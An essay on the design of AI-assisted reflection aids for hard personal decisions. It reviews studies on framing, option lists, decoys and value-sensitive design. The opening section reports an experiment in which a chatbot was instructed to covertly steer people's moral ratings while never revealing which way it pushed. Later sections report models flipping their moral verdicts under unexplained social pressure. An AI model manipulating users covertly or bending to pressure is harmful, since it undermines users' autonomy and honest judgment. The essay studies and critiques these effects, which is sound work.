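Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a whole conversation of this kind at the University of Hong Kong. The 53 participants, whose average age was 23, read eight short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They rated each event from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the participant's rating. In the other four, which served as the control, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. ByteDance's language model Doubao 1.5 Pro ran both versions. Participants spoke aloud and read the replies on a screen.

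The instructions for the steering chatbot described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and gave it the goal of subtly influencing the participant's rating. If the participant rated the event above 5, the chatbot was to bring up considerations that made the event seem less serious, such as motives, the pressure of the situation and whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it was to bring up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences, the duties of a role and alternatives the wrongdoer had ignored. It had to present these through questions and comparisons without judging the participant, end each turn with a question, and never reveal which way it was pushing.

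The chatbot was not instructed to state anything false, and a fair-minded ethics teacher might raise any consideration on either list. The chatbot steered people by using only one list with each person. The lists also resemble the two openings written for the daughter, since the pressure of the situation leads to questions about her sleep, and the duties of a role lead to questions about her promise. A designer could write either list in good faith, like the nurse and the chaplain who might have written those openings.

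Ratings moved in the intended direction. For steered events that participants had initially rated below 5, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation, and it was 4.67 when they rated the events again 14 to 16 days later. These averages cover the 26 of the 47 returning participants who had rated at least one steered event below 5. For steered events initially rated above 5, the average among all 47 fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Ratings of the control events did not change significantly, going from 5.58 to 5.55 to 5.38. The chatbot's instructions didn't mention punishment, and the conversations had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

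### How much the experiment shows

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so its effect is hard to distinguish from regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The control average can't rule this out, because it combines high ratings that drift down with low ratings that drift up. The study's overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness, because it counts any movement towards the middle as a success in the steered rounds but lets upward and downward movements cancel in the control rounds.

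Teng and colleagues deal with part of the problem in their supplement by splitting the control ratings into those above and those below 5. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes of a conversation, while the steered ratings did. The difference was clear for the stricter direction (p = 0.008) and borderline for the more lenient one (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate shift.

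The evidence for a lasting change is weaker. The supplement compares ratings given just after the conversation with those given at the two-week follow-up. Control ratings above 5 fell significantly, as expected from regression to the mean, while the steered ones held steady. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if only the control ratings fell, the two groups' ratings moved closer together, so some of the chatbot's apparent effect had disappeared. A proper test would compare the two groups' changes from first rating to follow-up, and Teng and colleagues don't report one.

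They also claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, although their own tests found no significant difference between the ratings after the conversation and those at follow-up. They base this claim on effect sizes that don't match their other statistics. For the overall measure, the reported Cohen's *d* rises from 0.18 to 0.41, while the test statistic falls from 3.51 to 2.08. Converting those test statistics gives effect sizes that fall from about 0.49 to 0.31. For the stricter direction, the paper reports an immediate effect of 1.58, but dividing the change in the average rating by the typical spread of ratings gives about 0.95.

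The experiment also had no condition in which people discussed the event with a chatbot that wasn't steering. Five minutes of open conversation about a small wrong might moderate an extreme rating even without steering, since people usually think of an excuse or a harm they had missed. Assigning the direction of steering at random would have separated its effect from that of conversation, because the chatbot would have pushed half of the people with high ratings toward even higher ones. The chatbot's instructions called for a random direction only when the rating was exactly 5.

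The conclusion that participants did not notice the steering is based on two other ratings, which showed that they liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is leading them and still like the chatbot, and it's unclear what being convincing meant in a chat about cats and dogs. With 53 people, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that there was no difference. Asking participants at the end what the chatbot had been trying to do would have been more informative.

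Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. The comparison is loose because that study used a different task. Teng and colleagues' participants judged strangers' minor offences, with 13 seconds for each rating. The daughter knows her father and has thought about her promise for months, which may make her harder to sway, though she has not yet decided how much the promise counts. The experiment gives fair evidence that a chatbot supplying one side's considerations can shift moral ratings within minutes. It doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, since the chatbot was also told to use comparisons and brief statements of principle.

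### How models' own verdicts change with the question

Teng and colleagues chose the direction their chatbot pushed. With an ordinary chatbot, the direction depends largely on what the model treats as relevant, which can change with how the person tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They had four AI models judge who was at fault, then rewrote the stories without changing the underlying conflict and asked again.

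Models gave a different verdict about 8% of the time when asked the same thing twice, so rates of change below that mean little. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. In one story, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for a cup of caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, but three blamed him when the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

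The form of the request had as much influence. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. When the researchers gave the models only the story and no instruction to judge, 55% of verdicts differed from the original ones, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. Some of that 55% is noise, because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed on only 66%. The fall in blame is too large for this noise to explain, and it suggests that a model that judges harshly when told to judge will mostly comfort and advise when it isn't told to.

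Pressure from other people also changes models' answers. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favored a particular answer, without giving a reason. On factual questions, the models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones (40% against 32%). On moral questions, they changed about 37% of their answers whether the pressure pointed towards the benchmark's answer or away from it. Kim and Flanigan take this to mean that the models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50% of the moral questions, no better than chance, so its answers may be a poor standard for judging which pressure is good. The amount of change doesn't depend on the benchmark, and it varied by model from about one answer in ten to two in three.

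The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. Both studies measured verdicts, whereas a reflection aid mostly asks questions. Neither study tested whether the things that change a model's verdict on who is at fault also change the questions it asks, but that seems likely. If they do, even a remark such as "my brother says I'm being selfish" could change which questions the daughter gets.

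### Split ballots for questions that an AI writes

Rugg's method, which pollsters call a split ballot, can show whether a question's wording affects the answers. Gallup used it in August 1998, after Bill Clinton gave a speech admitting to a relationship with Monica Lewinsky. The share of Americans who viewed him favorably had fallen from 58% before the speech to 40% just after it, but Gallup had also changed its question, from an overall opinion of Clinton to an opinion of him "as a person". The next day it gave each wording to a random half of a new sample, and found no great change in opinion under the old wording. Frankovic, who describes this case, also reports that CBS News found different levels of support for the Iraq war depending on whether the question mentioned "removing Saddam Hussein from power". That difference later shrank or vanished, so an audit of wording can go out of date.

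A designer can run a split ballot on the parts of a chatbot she controls, such as the opening question and the model's instructions, but not on every question it writes, because each one may appear only once. She could randomly split volunteers into two groups and have both work through the daughter's decision, one with a chatbot that opens by asking about sleep and the other with a chatbot that opens by asking about the promise. If one group ends up clearly more inclined towards Elm House, the opening is influencing the result. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, detecting a gap as large as Rugg's would take about 80 people in each group, and detecting the 7-point change in Clinton's honesty rating would take about 800. A company with millions of users could find that many more easily than a hospital that prints worksheets, but it should ask for their consent, since some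 of them will be facing the decision in real life.

A simpler audit tests the model without users. The designer sends it several versions of the daughter's first message and counts how often its questions raise each consideration. She also has to repeat identical messages many times, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, to learn how much the questions vary by chance. This would show whether the model raises different considerations for a tired daughter than for a loyal one, but not whether those differences change what people decide.

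Kang's pilot study suggests caution about using language models in place of human respondents. He put pairs of yes-or-no questions to a small open model in both orders and measured the probability it gave to each answer. In 17 of 18 pairs, the model was almost certain of one answer, so there was no spread of opinion for the order to shift. Several results also changed when he swapped the labels that stood for yes and no. He tested only one small model, but designers can easily check any other for the same two problems before using it in place of people.

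Even a well-run split ballot compares averages, so a question that pushes exhausted carers towards Elm House and devoted ones away from it could leave the two halves looking the same. When the halves do differ, the designer still can't tell which wording to keep, because there's no neutral third version to measure them against. The method can also test only the wordings someone thought to compare. If neither version of the chatbot mentions that the daughter could ask her father what he wants now, the two halves may agree closely, and the designer will find nothing wrong.

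## Assistants that point out what a user has overlooked, and the critique of value-sensitive design

A research group at Delft University of Technology has worked on assistants that look for gaps in what a user writes. These assistants sort the user's thoughts about a decision into kinds and then ask about the kinds that are scarce. Few tools attempt this much, and only 12 of the 134 systems that Akhtar scored support reflection beyond description. To find omissions, an assistant needs a list of what complete thinking contains, and its designers have to write that list.

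### Seven kinds of thought

*Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE, a scheme for coding what people write before a big decision. It is based on a model for judging students' written reflections on past events, which Ullmann had distilled from 24 earlier models. Three coders tried an adapted version on six people's reflections and revised it to suit future decisions. The final scheme has seven categories: beliefs, difficulties, experiences, feelings, intentions, insights that apply past experience to the decision, and perspectives other than the writer's own.

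The team then asked 40 adults to write about one of four decisions, such as whether to have children or whether to buy or rent a house. A chatbot introduced the topic and encouraged detail but otherwise stayed passive. The coders marked each thought, categorized it and noted whether the writer had elaborated it with reasons. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.69 where three people coded the same text and 0.79 where two did, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team measured the breadth of a person's reflection by the number of categories used and its depth by the share of thoughts elaborated.

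Participants used 3.2 of the seven categories on average, and nobody used all seven. Beliefs were the most common, while insights and other people's perspectives were the rarest. About 80% of participants elaborated fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet they rated their own breadth at 3.9 out of 5 and their depth at 4.0. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident or wanted to present their work well. But the breadth question asked how fully people had covered the "factors" of their situation, not how many categories they had used. One woman gave herself high marks because she had considered money and her husband's feelings, the two things that mattered most to her. A person who weighed money, schools and health entirely through beliefs would get PROBE's lowest breadth score.

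The team says it doesn't want to judge the quality of anyone's decision-making, but it concludes that most participants could benefit from help broadening and deepening their thoughts. This conclusion treats more categories and more elaboration as better. Of the participants, 80% said they would like such help. One participant, deciding whether to have children, wrote that her husband was terminally ill and that they would have no time for a child. PROBE counts this as one elaborated thought under "experience", although it might reasonably settle the question for her. The team acknowledges that it treats all categories equally and recommends research on how to weight them.

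### From a score to the next question

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of the group's conversational assistant, which sorts thoughts into only three main categories. Internal thoughts are about feelings and personal values. External thoughts are about facts, constraints and other people with a stake in the decision. Experiential thoughts draw on the past. A fourth category, "other", holds the rest. The user first writes down, without help, everything she can think of. A small language model running on the group's own servers then splits her text into main thoughts and their elaborations, and sorts the main thoughts into the categories.

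The assistant gives each category a score, S = B + E, where B is the number of main thoughts in it and E is the number of their elaborations. It treats the category with the highest score as a possible fixation and the one with the lowest as the gap. On each turn, it chooses at random, with fixed odds, whether to broaden or deepen the conversation. To broaden, it picks a question from a short script for the lowest-scoring category. To deepen, it finds the category with the least elaboration per thought (the lowest S/B) and has the language model write a follow-up about the least elaborated thought there. It avoids repeating questions and gives lower priority to thoughts that drew short answers. After each reply, it updates the scores.

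Suppose the daughter writes that she is worn out because her father wakes her three times a night, and that she feels guilty whenever she thinks about moving him to a home. These are two internal thoughts, one of them elaborated, so they score 3. She adds that the nurse expects him to need help all day soon (external, 1) and that her aunt was miserable in a home (experiential, 1). She also writes that she promised her father never to put him in a home, because he was afraid of dying among strangers. The promise and its elaboration add 2 points, but they don't clearly fit any of the scheme's categories.

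| How the model files the promise | Internal | External | Experiential | Gap it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a personal value | 5 | 1 | 1 | A tie between the other two |
| As another person's stake | 3 | 3 | 1 | Past experience |
| As a past event | 3 | 1 | 3 | Outside facts and constraints |

The next broadening question therefore depends on how the model categorizes the promise, which she never sees. If the model treats the promise as a past event, she gets a question about what supports the move or stands in its way. If it treats the promise as her father's stake, she gets one about her own or her friends' experiences. Either question might help her, but none of the eight in the script is about what she owes anyone. The assistant would not look for the consideration that may matter most, which is whether the promise still binds her and whether her father would release her from it.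 The categories record whether a thought comes from within, from outside or from the past, so duty has no category of its own, and no category is left empty when a duty is missing. The deepening questions might reach the subject because she mentioned the promise herself, but they could not introduce it, since the model's instructions forbid it to suggest new perspectives.

PROBE would have come closer because it has a separate category for other people's perspectives. In the later scheme, the nurse's forecast alone raises the external score, even if the daughter never considers her father's point of view.

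### What the even spread rests on

The assistant redirects people because its designers believe that good decisions draw on "head, heart and gut" together. They support this by citing a 2006 management book on how companies develop leaders. They say that measuring the effect on people's decisions would take long-term studies, which they haven't done. The ideal is plausible, since someone who thinks only about money may well regret it, but a person can also have good reason to rely on one of the three more than the others.

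In the experiment, 128 people facing a big decision, such as changing jobs or caring for a relative, first wrote alone and then talked with one of two assistants for at least ten turns. Half used the assistant that keeps scores. The other half used the same language model without scores, instructed to broaden and deepen their reflection across head, heart and gut. A program then counted words associated with reasoning, emotion and intuition. People who used the scoring assistant used less reasoning language (Cohen's *d* = −0.51) and more emotional (0.35) and intuitive (0.24) language. Of this group, 72% agreed that the questions had helped them integrate head, heart and gut, compared with 44% of the other group. The groups did not differ in how much they felt the questions had helped them elaborate.

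Much of the change in language could come directly from the script. Its questions about emotions invite emotional words, and its questions about past experiences invite past-tense verbs, which the program counts as a sign of intuition. The results are good evidence that a designer's categories change what people write about, but they don't show that anyone's thinking improved. The comparison assistant drew mainly reasoning language from people, however they had written at first, although its instructions named heart and gut as well as head. So a designer who lets a language model choose the questions doesn't get a neutral spread of them.

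Tarvirdians and colleagues also conclude that the scoring assistant kept each person's dominant style while the other assistant flattened it. The effect sizes support this conclusion less strongly than the researchers suggest. Among people who began with the most intuitive language, the effect size for intuition was −1.86 with the scoring assistant and −1.60 with the other. Among those who began with the most emotional language, the effect size for emotion was −1.14 with both. If the negative figures mean a fall in both conditions, the scoring assistant reduced people's favored kind of language at least as much as the other did. Some fall was likely anyway because of regression to the mean, since the researchers grouped people by their high first scores.

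### Asking people why their thoughts are uneven

The group's next study, *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026), tested the assumption that an uneven spread is a fault. The assistant now paused whenever it would have redirected the conversation. A side panel described the pattern the assistant had found and asked whether the user recognized it and why it might exist. The user then chose what to explore next, without being shown which direction the assistant would have taken.

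Across 232 such pauses with 62 people, the most common explanation (27.6%) was that the person had deliberately put one aspect first. Others named an emotion, a habit of thinking or the nature of the decision, and 6.9% didn't know. In one group of 19 pauses with similar scores, people gave eight of the researchers' nine kinds of explanation, but the assistant would have treated all 19 the same way. Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may be rationalizations. Only one person sorted them, and four language models that repeated the sorting agreed with her only moderately (0.42 to 0.50). Even so, an assistant that silently corrects uneven thinking would often be correcting a deliberate choice.

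People picked the assistant's preferred direction in 45.3% of the pauses. When they continued the conversation, 74.4% of their choices led away from the category they had focused on most. The researchers believe that pointing out the pattern helped people broaden their thinking. But if the panel offered all three categories, random choices would have led away from the dominant one about 67% of the time. The study also had no group that continued without the panel.

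The panel is still a better design than silent redirection, because the daughter can reply that she keeps returning to her guilt on purpose. But she is limited to the designer's categories. She can choose feelings, outside conditions or experiences, or stop, with no option for "what I owe him". Telling someone that her thoughts are uneven also suggests that the unevenness needs explaining. In a fifth of the pauses, people responded by diagnosing a psychological tendency in themselves.

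### Six journaling apps

Companies that sell journaling apps make similar choices and explain them less. Kim and colleagues used six apps (Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper), read their documentation and marketing, and compared them on ten design tensions, each ranging from user-led to system-led. Two of these tensions are who starts the reflection and who decides what an entry means. Day One leaves both largely to the user and offers themed templates. Mindsera summarizes entries automatically and can rate the writer's state in percentages, such as 25% stress and 75% frustration. None of the apps that interpret entries explained how they do it.

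By default, Wysa sends a user who reports continuing stress to a gratitude list. If the daughter wrote that she was exhausted, the app would ask her to list things she was thankful for. This would put her mood on the agenda and leave out the question of who else could look after her father. Nothing in the exchange would be false, and the exercise might make many users feel better.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of these apps, too few to support firm conclusions. Sixteen wanted to start their reflections always or mostly by themselves. Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts. All 20 found it moderately or very helpful for AI to help them expand an entry, for example through prompts, and 15 said the same of summaries. They were warier of the AI's wording than of its questions, although the steering chatbot in the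 Hong Kong experiment ended every turn with a question.

The researchers judge the apps by five principles drawn from Aristotle's ethics and from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. One principle is that an app should support ethical growth over a lifetime. When asked what they wanted from journaling, 11 of the 20 users chose managing emotions and reducing stress, while six chose reflecting on their values and making thoughtful decisions. The dispute over value-sensitive design is largely about whether designers should follow the users or the philosophers in such cases.

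### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design is a method for building human values into technology from the start, alongside goals such as speed and ease of use. Batya Friedman introduced it in the 1990s, and her group at the University of Washington developed it. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) explains that the method defines values broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", but gives most weight to those with ethical importance. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, they work out which values are at stake, drawing on philosophy or on people's expectations. In empirical investigations, they study the people concerned, often through surveys. In technical investigations, they examine which system features would support or obstruct those values.

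*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) sets out steps for designers to follow. They start from a value, a technology or a setting, then identify the direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and the indirect ones, whom it affects. Next they list the benefits and harms for each group, match these to values and look for conflicts. For an aid on dementia care, the daughter is a direct stakeholder, and her father, her brother and the staff of Elm House are indirect ones. A designer who followed these steps would have to ask how a move would affect the father. The three-category assistant can overlook him because it starts from kinds of thought, so starting from the people affected works better on this point.

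Critics object first that value-sensitive design starts from a ready-made list of values. In an early paper, Friedman and Kahn recommended 12, including welfare, ownership, autonomy and privacy. Le Dantec and colleagues thought such a list directs designers' attention before they have learned what matters to the people they are designing for. Borning and Muller added that the method is biased towards Western, liberal and civic values, according to *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019). In a family that takes it for granted that children care for their parents, a designer who begins with autonomy will ask the daughter what she wants for herself, which already favours her autonomy over that duty.

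Researchers still use such lists. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the standing instructions that developers give to chatbots, participants chose up to five of 13 listed values for each topic and later rated all 13. These answers can show how people rank the values on the list, but not whether a value is missing from it.

Defenders reply that the list is only a prompt. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024) describes it as something for designers to consider, and notes strong support for drawing values directly from each project's stakeholders. This fairly answers the objection that the method confines designers to 12 values. But query theory gives designers a reason to interview carers before they open the list, since reading the listed values first could make others harder to think of. Designers might also start from harms.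 In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) watched 18 designers develop ideas for AI products, each around a value they had chosen. The designers noticed possible harms more readily than they could describe what fulfilling the value would look like.

The second objection is more fundamental. In 2011 Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that asking stakeholders for their values reveals what they desire, not what they ought to value, so the method can't separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". Suppose most carers in a survey say they want to feel less guilty. A designer could treat relief from guilt as a value and write an aid that mentions promises as little as possible. But guilt may be a sign that the daughter owes her father something, and the designer can't learn from a survey whether it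 is. Manders-Huits, like Jacobs and Huldtgren, therefore wants designers to adopt an explicit ethical theory. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports their argument and adds virtue ethics, the tradition concerned with good character.

An explicit theory gives a designer grounds for ranking values and gives critics something definite to dispute, but the designer still has to choose the theory. An aid built on virtue ethics might have the user consider what a loyal and honest daughter would do, while one built on maximizing welfare might have her consider which arrangement would leave the whole family best off. Some defenders prefer to combine the values of many people, and *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* cites experts who recommend adding them up or alternating between them. Combining values doesn't answer Manders-Huits, because a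 wish doesn't become a moral value when many people share it.

Reflection aids can answer this objection better because they can leave the ranking of values to the user, whereas a system that allocates school places must rank values to work. The designer of an aid does not need a theory of whether guilt outweighs sleep in the daughter's case, but she does need some view of which considerations deserve a mention, so the objection still applies to that choice.

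### Choosing who takes part

In participatory design, the people who will use or live with a technology help to design it. This seems the natural remedy for an aid that carries its designer's values, and *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) describes how to do it for chatbots. Participants can contribute considerations that no list contains. For example, someone who once made the same promise to her mother might say she wishes she had asked to be released from it while her mother could still do so.

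But the designer decides whom to invite. Carers who moved a parent into a home may want the aid to raise exhaustion early, and those who kept a parent at home may want it to raise loyalty. Both groups have reasons to defend what they did. Carers who are still deciding are the least likely to have time for a workshop. People in the early stages of dementia could speak for themselves, but the father probably can't, so somebody has to speak for him. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) compares groups' priorities partly to find blind spots in what AI practitioners and researchers assume, and a workshop with only one kind of carer can have blind spots too.

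When participants disagree, the designer must also settle the dispute or choose a procedure for settling it. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* describes conflicts between stakeholders and between values as an unsolved challenge for value-sensitive design. A vote would drop a consideration that matters greatly to a few people, and an aid that raised every consideration would be too long for a tired carer to finish.

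Participatory design therefore shifts much of the problem to the choice of participants, but it is still worthwhile. A hospital can publish who took part, and a carers' group can object that nobody with dementia did. That is much easier than discovering that a language model has classified a promise as a past event. Participatory design helps most when participants can reject the designer's questions and categories as well as choose among them.

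When the aid uses an AI model, the finished product must also follow the participants' decisions. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) warns that systems that learn can lose the values their designers built in. If the participants decided that the aid should ask whether a parent would release the carer from a promise, the designer could write that question into a fixed script. If she only mentions it in the model's instructions, she has to test whether the model asks it, including when the carer talks only about her sleep.

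## Option lists, decoys and agendas

In the 1970s the economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to have and of what kinds. Early meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those. The club would decide by majority vote at one final meeting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how Plott and Levine designed the order of votes to produce the fleet one of them wanted, which the club chose.

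Each vote divided the remaining fleets into sets, and members voted for a set. To predict the result, Plott and Levine had to guess how people vote when a set contains some fleets they like and some they dislike. One member may vote for the set containing her favourite, while another avoids the set containing the fleet he likes least. Plott and Levine's theory treated each member's choice of rule as random, so a planner could estimate how a large group would divide without knowing how any one person would vote. They then ran voting experiments and concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental".

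The order of questions can determine the outcome of a vote. Suppose the daughter, her brother and her husband vote on her father's care, and each always votes for the side that includes their favourite option. The brother prefers that she carry on as now, then a live-in carer, then Elm House. The daughter prefers a live-in carer, then Elm House, then carrying on. The husband, who does not want a stranger in the house, prefers Elm House, then carrying on, then a live-in carer.

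| First question | Result | Second question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should he stay at home or move? | Stay, 2 to 1 | Carry on, or a live-in carer? | She carries on, 2 to 1 |
| Should we manage alone or pay for care? | Pay, 2 to 1 | A live-in carer, or Elm House? | A live-in carer, 2 to 1 |
| Do we want a live-in carer? | No, 2 to 1 | Carry on, or Elm House? | Elm House, 2 to 1 |

Everyone's preferences are the same in every row, and all three first questions are reasonable. Whoever chooses the first question decides the outcome, because no option has majority support against both of the others. Two of the three family members prefer carrying on to a live-in carer, two prefer a live-in carer to Elm House, and two prefer Elm House to carrying on.

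Voters who look ahead can resist this. In the first row, the daughter could foresee that a vote to stay would leave her carrying on alone, which she likes least, and vote for the move instead. Looking ahead like this is easy with three options but very hard with a few hundred. Plott and Levine cautioned that nobody yet knew how widely an agenda could control decisions, or the exact principles behind its influence.

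When the daughter uses a reflection aid alone, the three voters could be three considerations in her own mind, such as her father's wish to stay, her health and her family's privacy. If she answers each question by choosing the side that more of these considerations support, the order of the questions decides the outcome for her as it did for the family. The order shouldn't matter if she already ranks the options firmly. A chatbot that first asks whether her father could stay at home, and then asks only about ways of keeping him there, has taken Elm House off the agenda after one answer.

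### Options that never reach the list

*Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) notes that groups facing many alternatives often narrow the range before they vote, sometimes by common consent and sometimes through the chairman. The designer of a reflection aid does much of this narrowing before anyone uses it. Marketing researchers call the few options a person compares her consideration set. A person won't choose an option outside this set, however good it is.

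People seldom notice when a list leaves out an option, because nothing on the list shows the gap and comparing the listed options feels complete. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of possible faults and asked them to estimate how often each kind stops a car from starting. When the researchers removed several major faults from the diagram, people assigned only a little more probability to the branch for all other problems, far less than the missing faults deserved. A daughter who reads an aid with two well-described options for dementia care is in a similar position, and she knows less about that care than most drivers know about cars.

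Patient decision aids offer some evidence of how often option lists are incomplete. These booklets, videos or programs set out medical options and help patients judge them by their own values, and they are supposed to be complete. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, drew 20 at random from an international list of approved aids. She mapped the options and outcomes in each aid as a decision tree, then compared it with the tree she thought a full treatment of the decision required.

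Twelve of the 20 aids left branches undiscussed. The count is broad, since it includes an aid that omitted side effects and one that discussed false negatives from a genetic test but not false positives. Other aids left out whole options. One on preventing diabetes covered lifestyle changes with and without the drug metformin, but not the drug alone. Many aids offered two options when there were more, often by describing one treatment and grouping all the alternatives under "do not". Seven clearly merged several options into one, and an eighth possibly did. A patient can't compare diet, exercise and a different drug if the aid presents all of them as not taking the medicine.

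One of the 20 aids covers almost exactly the daughter's decision. It is for deciding whether a person who needs extra care should receive it at home or in a facility. It omits assisted living, in which residents have their own rooms or flats and staff help with daily tasks, although this service exists in the country where the aid was made.

The counts are rough. Gheondea-Eladi could not examine one of the 20 aids because it was not free, and the tree she used as a standard depends on her own view of what counts as an option. The paper gives two figures for the number of aids with ambiguous wording, 6 in its summary and 12 in its results. Still, she drew the sample at random from approved aids, so careless makers alone can't explain the gaps. She also warns that an aid whose options are easy to compare can create the illusion that nobody needs to look for others. A well-made table of two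 options may therefore be more likely than a messy leaflet to end the daughter's search.

### How a worse option changes the choice

Adding an option can also change what people choose, even if hardly anyone picks the new option. Frederick, Lee and Baskin tested this with gambles in an experiment in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014). Some people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. Others were also offered a 28% chance of winning $30.

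The third gamble is a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one rival and raises that rival's share of choices. It has the same odds as the $33 gamble but a smaller prize, so nobody has a reason to prefer it. It is not clearly worse than the $12 gamble, which has better odds but a smaller prize. With two options, 21% of people chose the $33 gamble, and 37% did with the decoy included. The average winnings from the two original gambles, $8.76 and $9.24, did not change.

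Huber, Payne and Puto first reported this effect in 1982. Their finding contradicted two assumptions in theories of choice. The first, called regularity, is that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing option. The second is that a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. The $33 gamble gained share even though the decoy resembles it.

Frederick and colleagues discuss two explanations for the decoy's effect. The first is that the decoy changes what looks like a good exchange rate. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, and a second gets 35 and costs $35,000, so each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000. A third car that gets 36 and costs $42,000 adds one mile per gallon for $7,000, which makes the second car look like a bargain. The second explanation is that the decoy widens the range on the attribute where the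 option it favors is weak, so that option's disadvantage looks smaller. In another of their experiments, the decoy gamble had a 23% chance of winning, which may have made a 28% chance seem less poor next to 73%.

In a reflection aid, a decoy might be a second residential home, Ash Lodge, that charges the same fees as Elm House but has fewer staff. A designer could include it to be thorough, because it is a real home nearby with vacancies. If the effect carries over, the daughter will be more inclined towards Elm House and less towards a live-in carer, even though she has learned nothing new about either option.

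### The dispute over realistic products

The decoy effect may not carry over to options that aren't described entirely by numbers. Most demonstrations before 2014 used only numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability rating of 7.2. Frederick and colleagues ran 19 studies in which people could taste or see the products, or read about them without a number for every feature, and none showed a decoy effect. The decoys included bruised apples, watered-down Kool-Aid, *Grease 2* and a bottled water with a disgusting name. The share choosing the option the decoy was meant to help rose in three studies, by at most five percentage points, stayed the same in two and fell in 14. Some of the falls occurred because a few people chose the decoy. Only the fall for bottled water, from 70% to 52%, passed the researchers' strict statistical test.

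They then returned to the gambles and changed only how they presented the odds. When they drew the chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, 34% of people chose the $33 gamble without the decoy and 35% chose it with the decoy. People could read the wheels well: when 511 picnickers in Boston judged similar ones, their average estimates were 71% for the 73% gamble and 28% for the 28% gamble. Asking them for these estimates before they chose did not restore the decoy effect.

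In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), Yang and Lynn reported a similar failure on a larger scale. They tried 91 times to produce the effect, with 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable results, fewer than expected if the effect were as strong as the literature suggested. The effect shrank when meaningful verbal descriptions or pictures distinguished the options.

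Itamar Simonson, who had studied the effect since the 1980s, replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*. He argued that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse than another option and nothing more important drives their choice, so the failures with flavours and films were unsurprising. He maintained that observations outside the laboratory and properly designed studies often show the effect, particularly where price is an attribute. He also thought that Frederick and colleagues should have replicated the earlier demonstrations more accurately.

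Simonson's first point explains some of the failures, since a love of grape flavour could easily outweigh any effect of a diluted drink. It does not explain the gambles very well. People rarely chose the decoy whether they saw numbers or wheels, so they probably noticed in both cases that it was worse. Price alone doesn't seem to be enough either, because there was no effect for hotel rooms shown with prices and photographs. Frederick and colleagues also tried to reproduce all five earlier demonstrations they knew of that had used more realistic options, and failed each time.

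The evidence best fits a decoy effect that depends on numbers people can compare along each attribute. Shoppers who handle the goods are therefore probably less exposed to it than users of reflection aids. Designers often present options in tables of fees, staffing ratios and satisfaction scores, and a chatbot will produce such a table on request. The decoy probably won't sway the daughter if she visits Elm House and Ash Lodge, but it might if she compares them in a table.

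### When a language model writes the list

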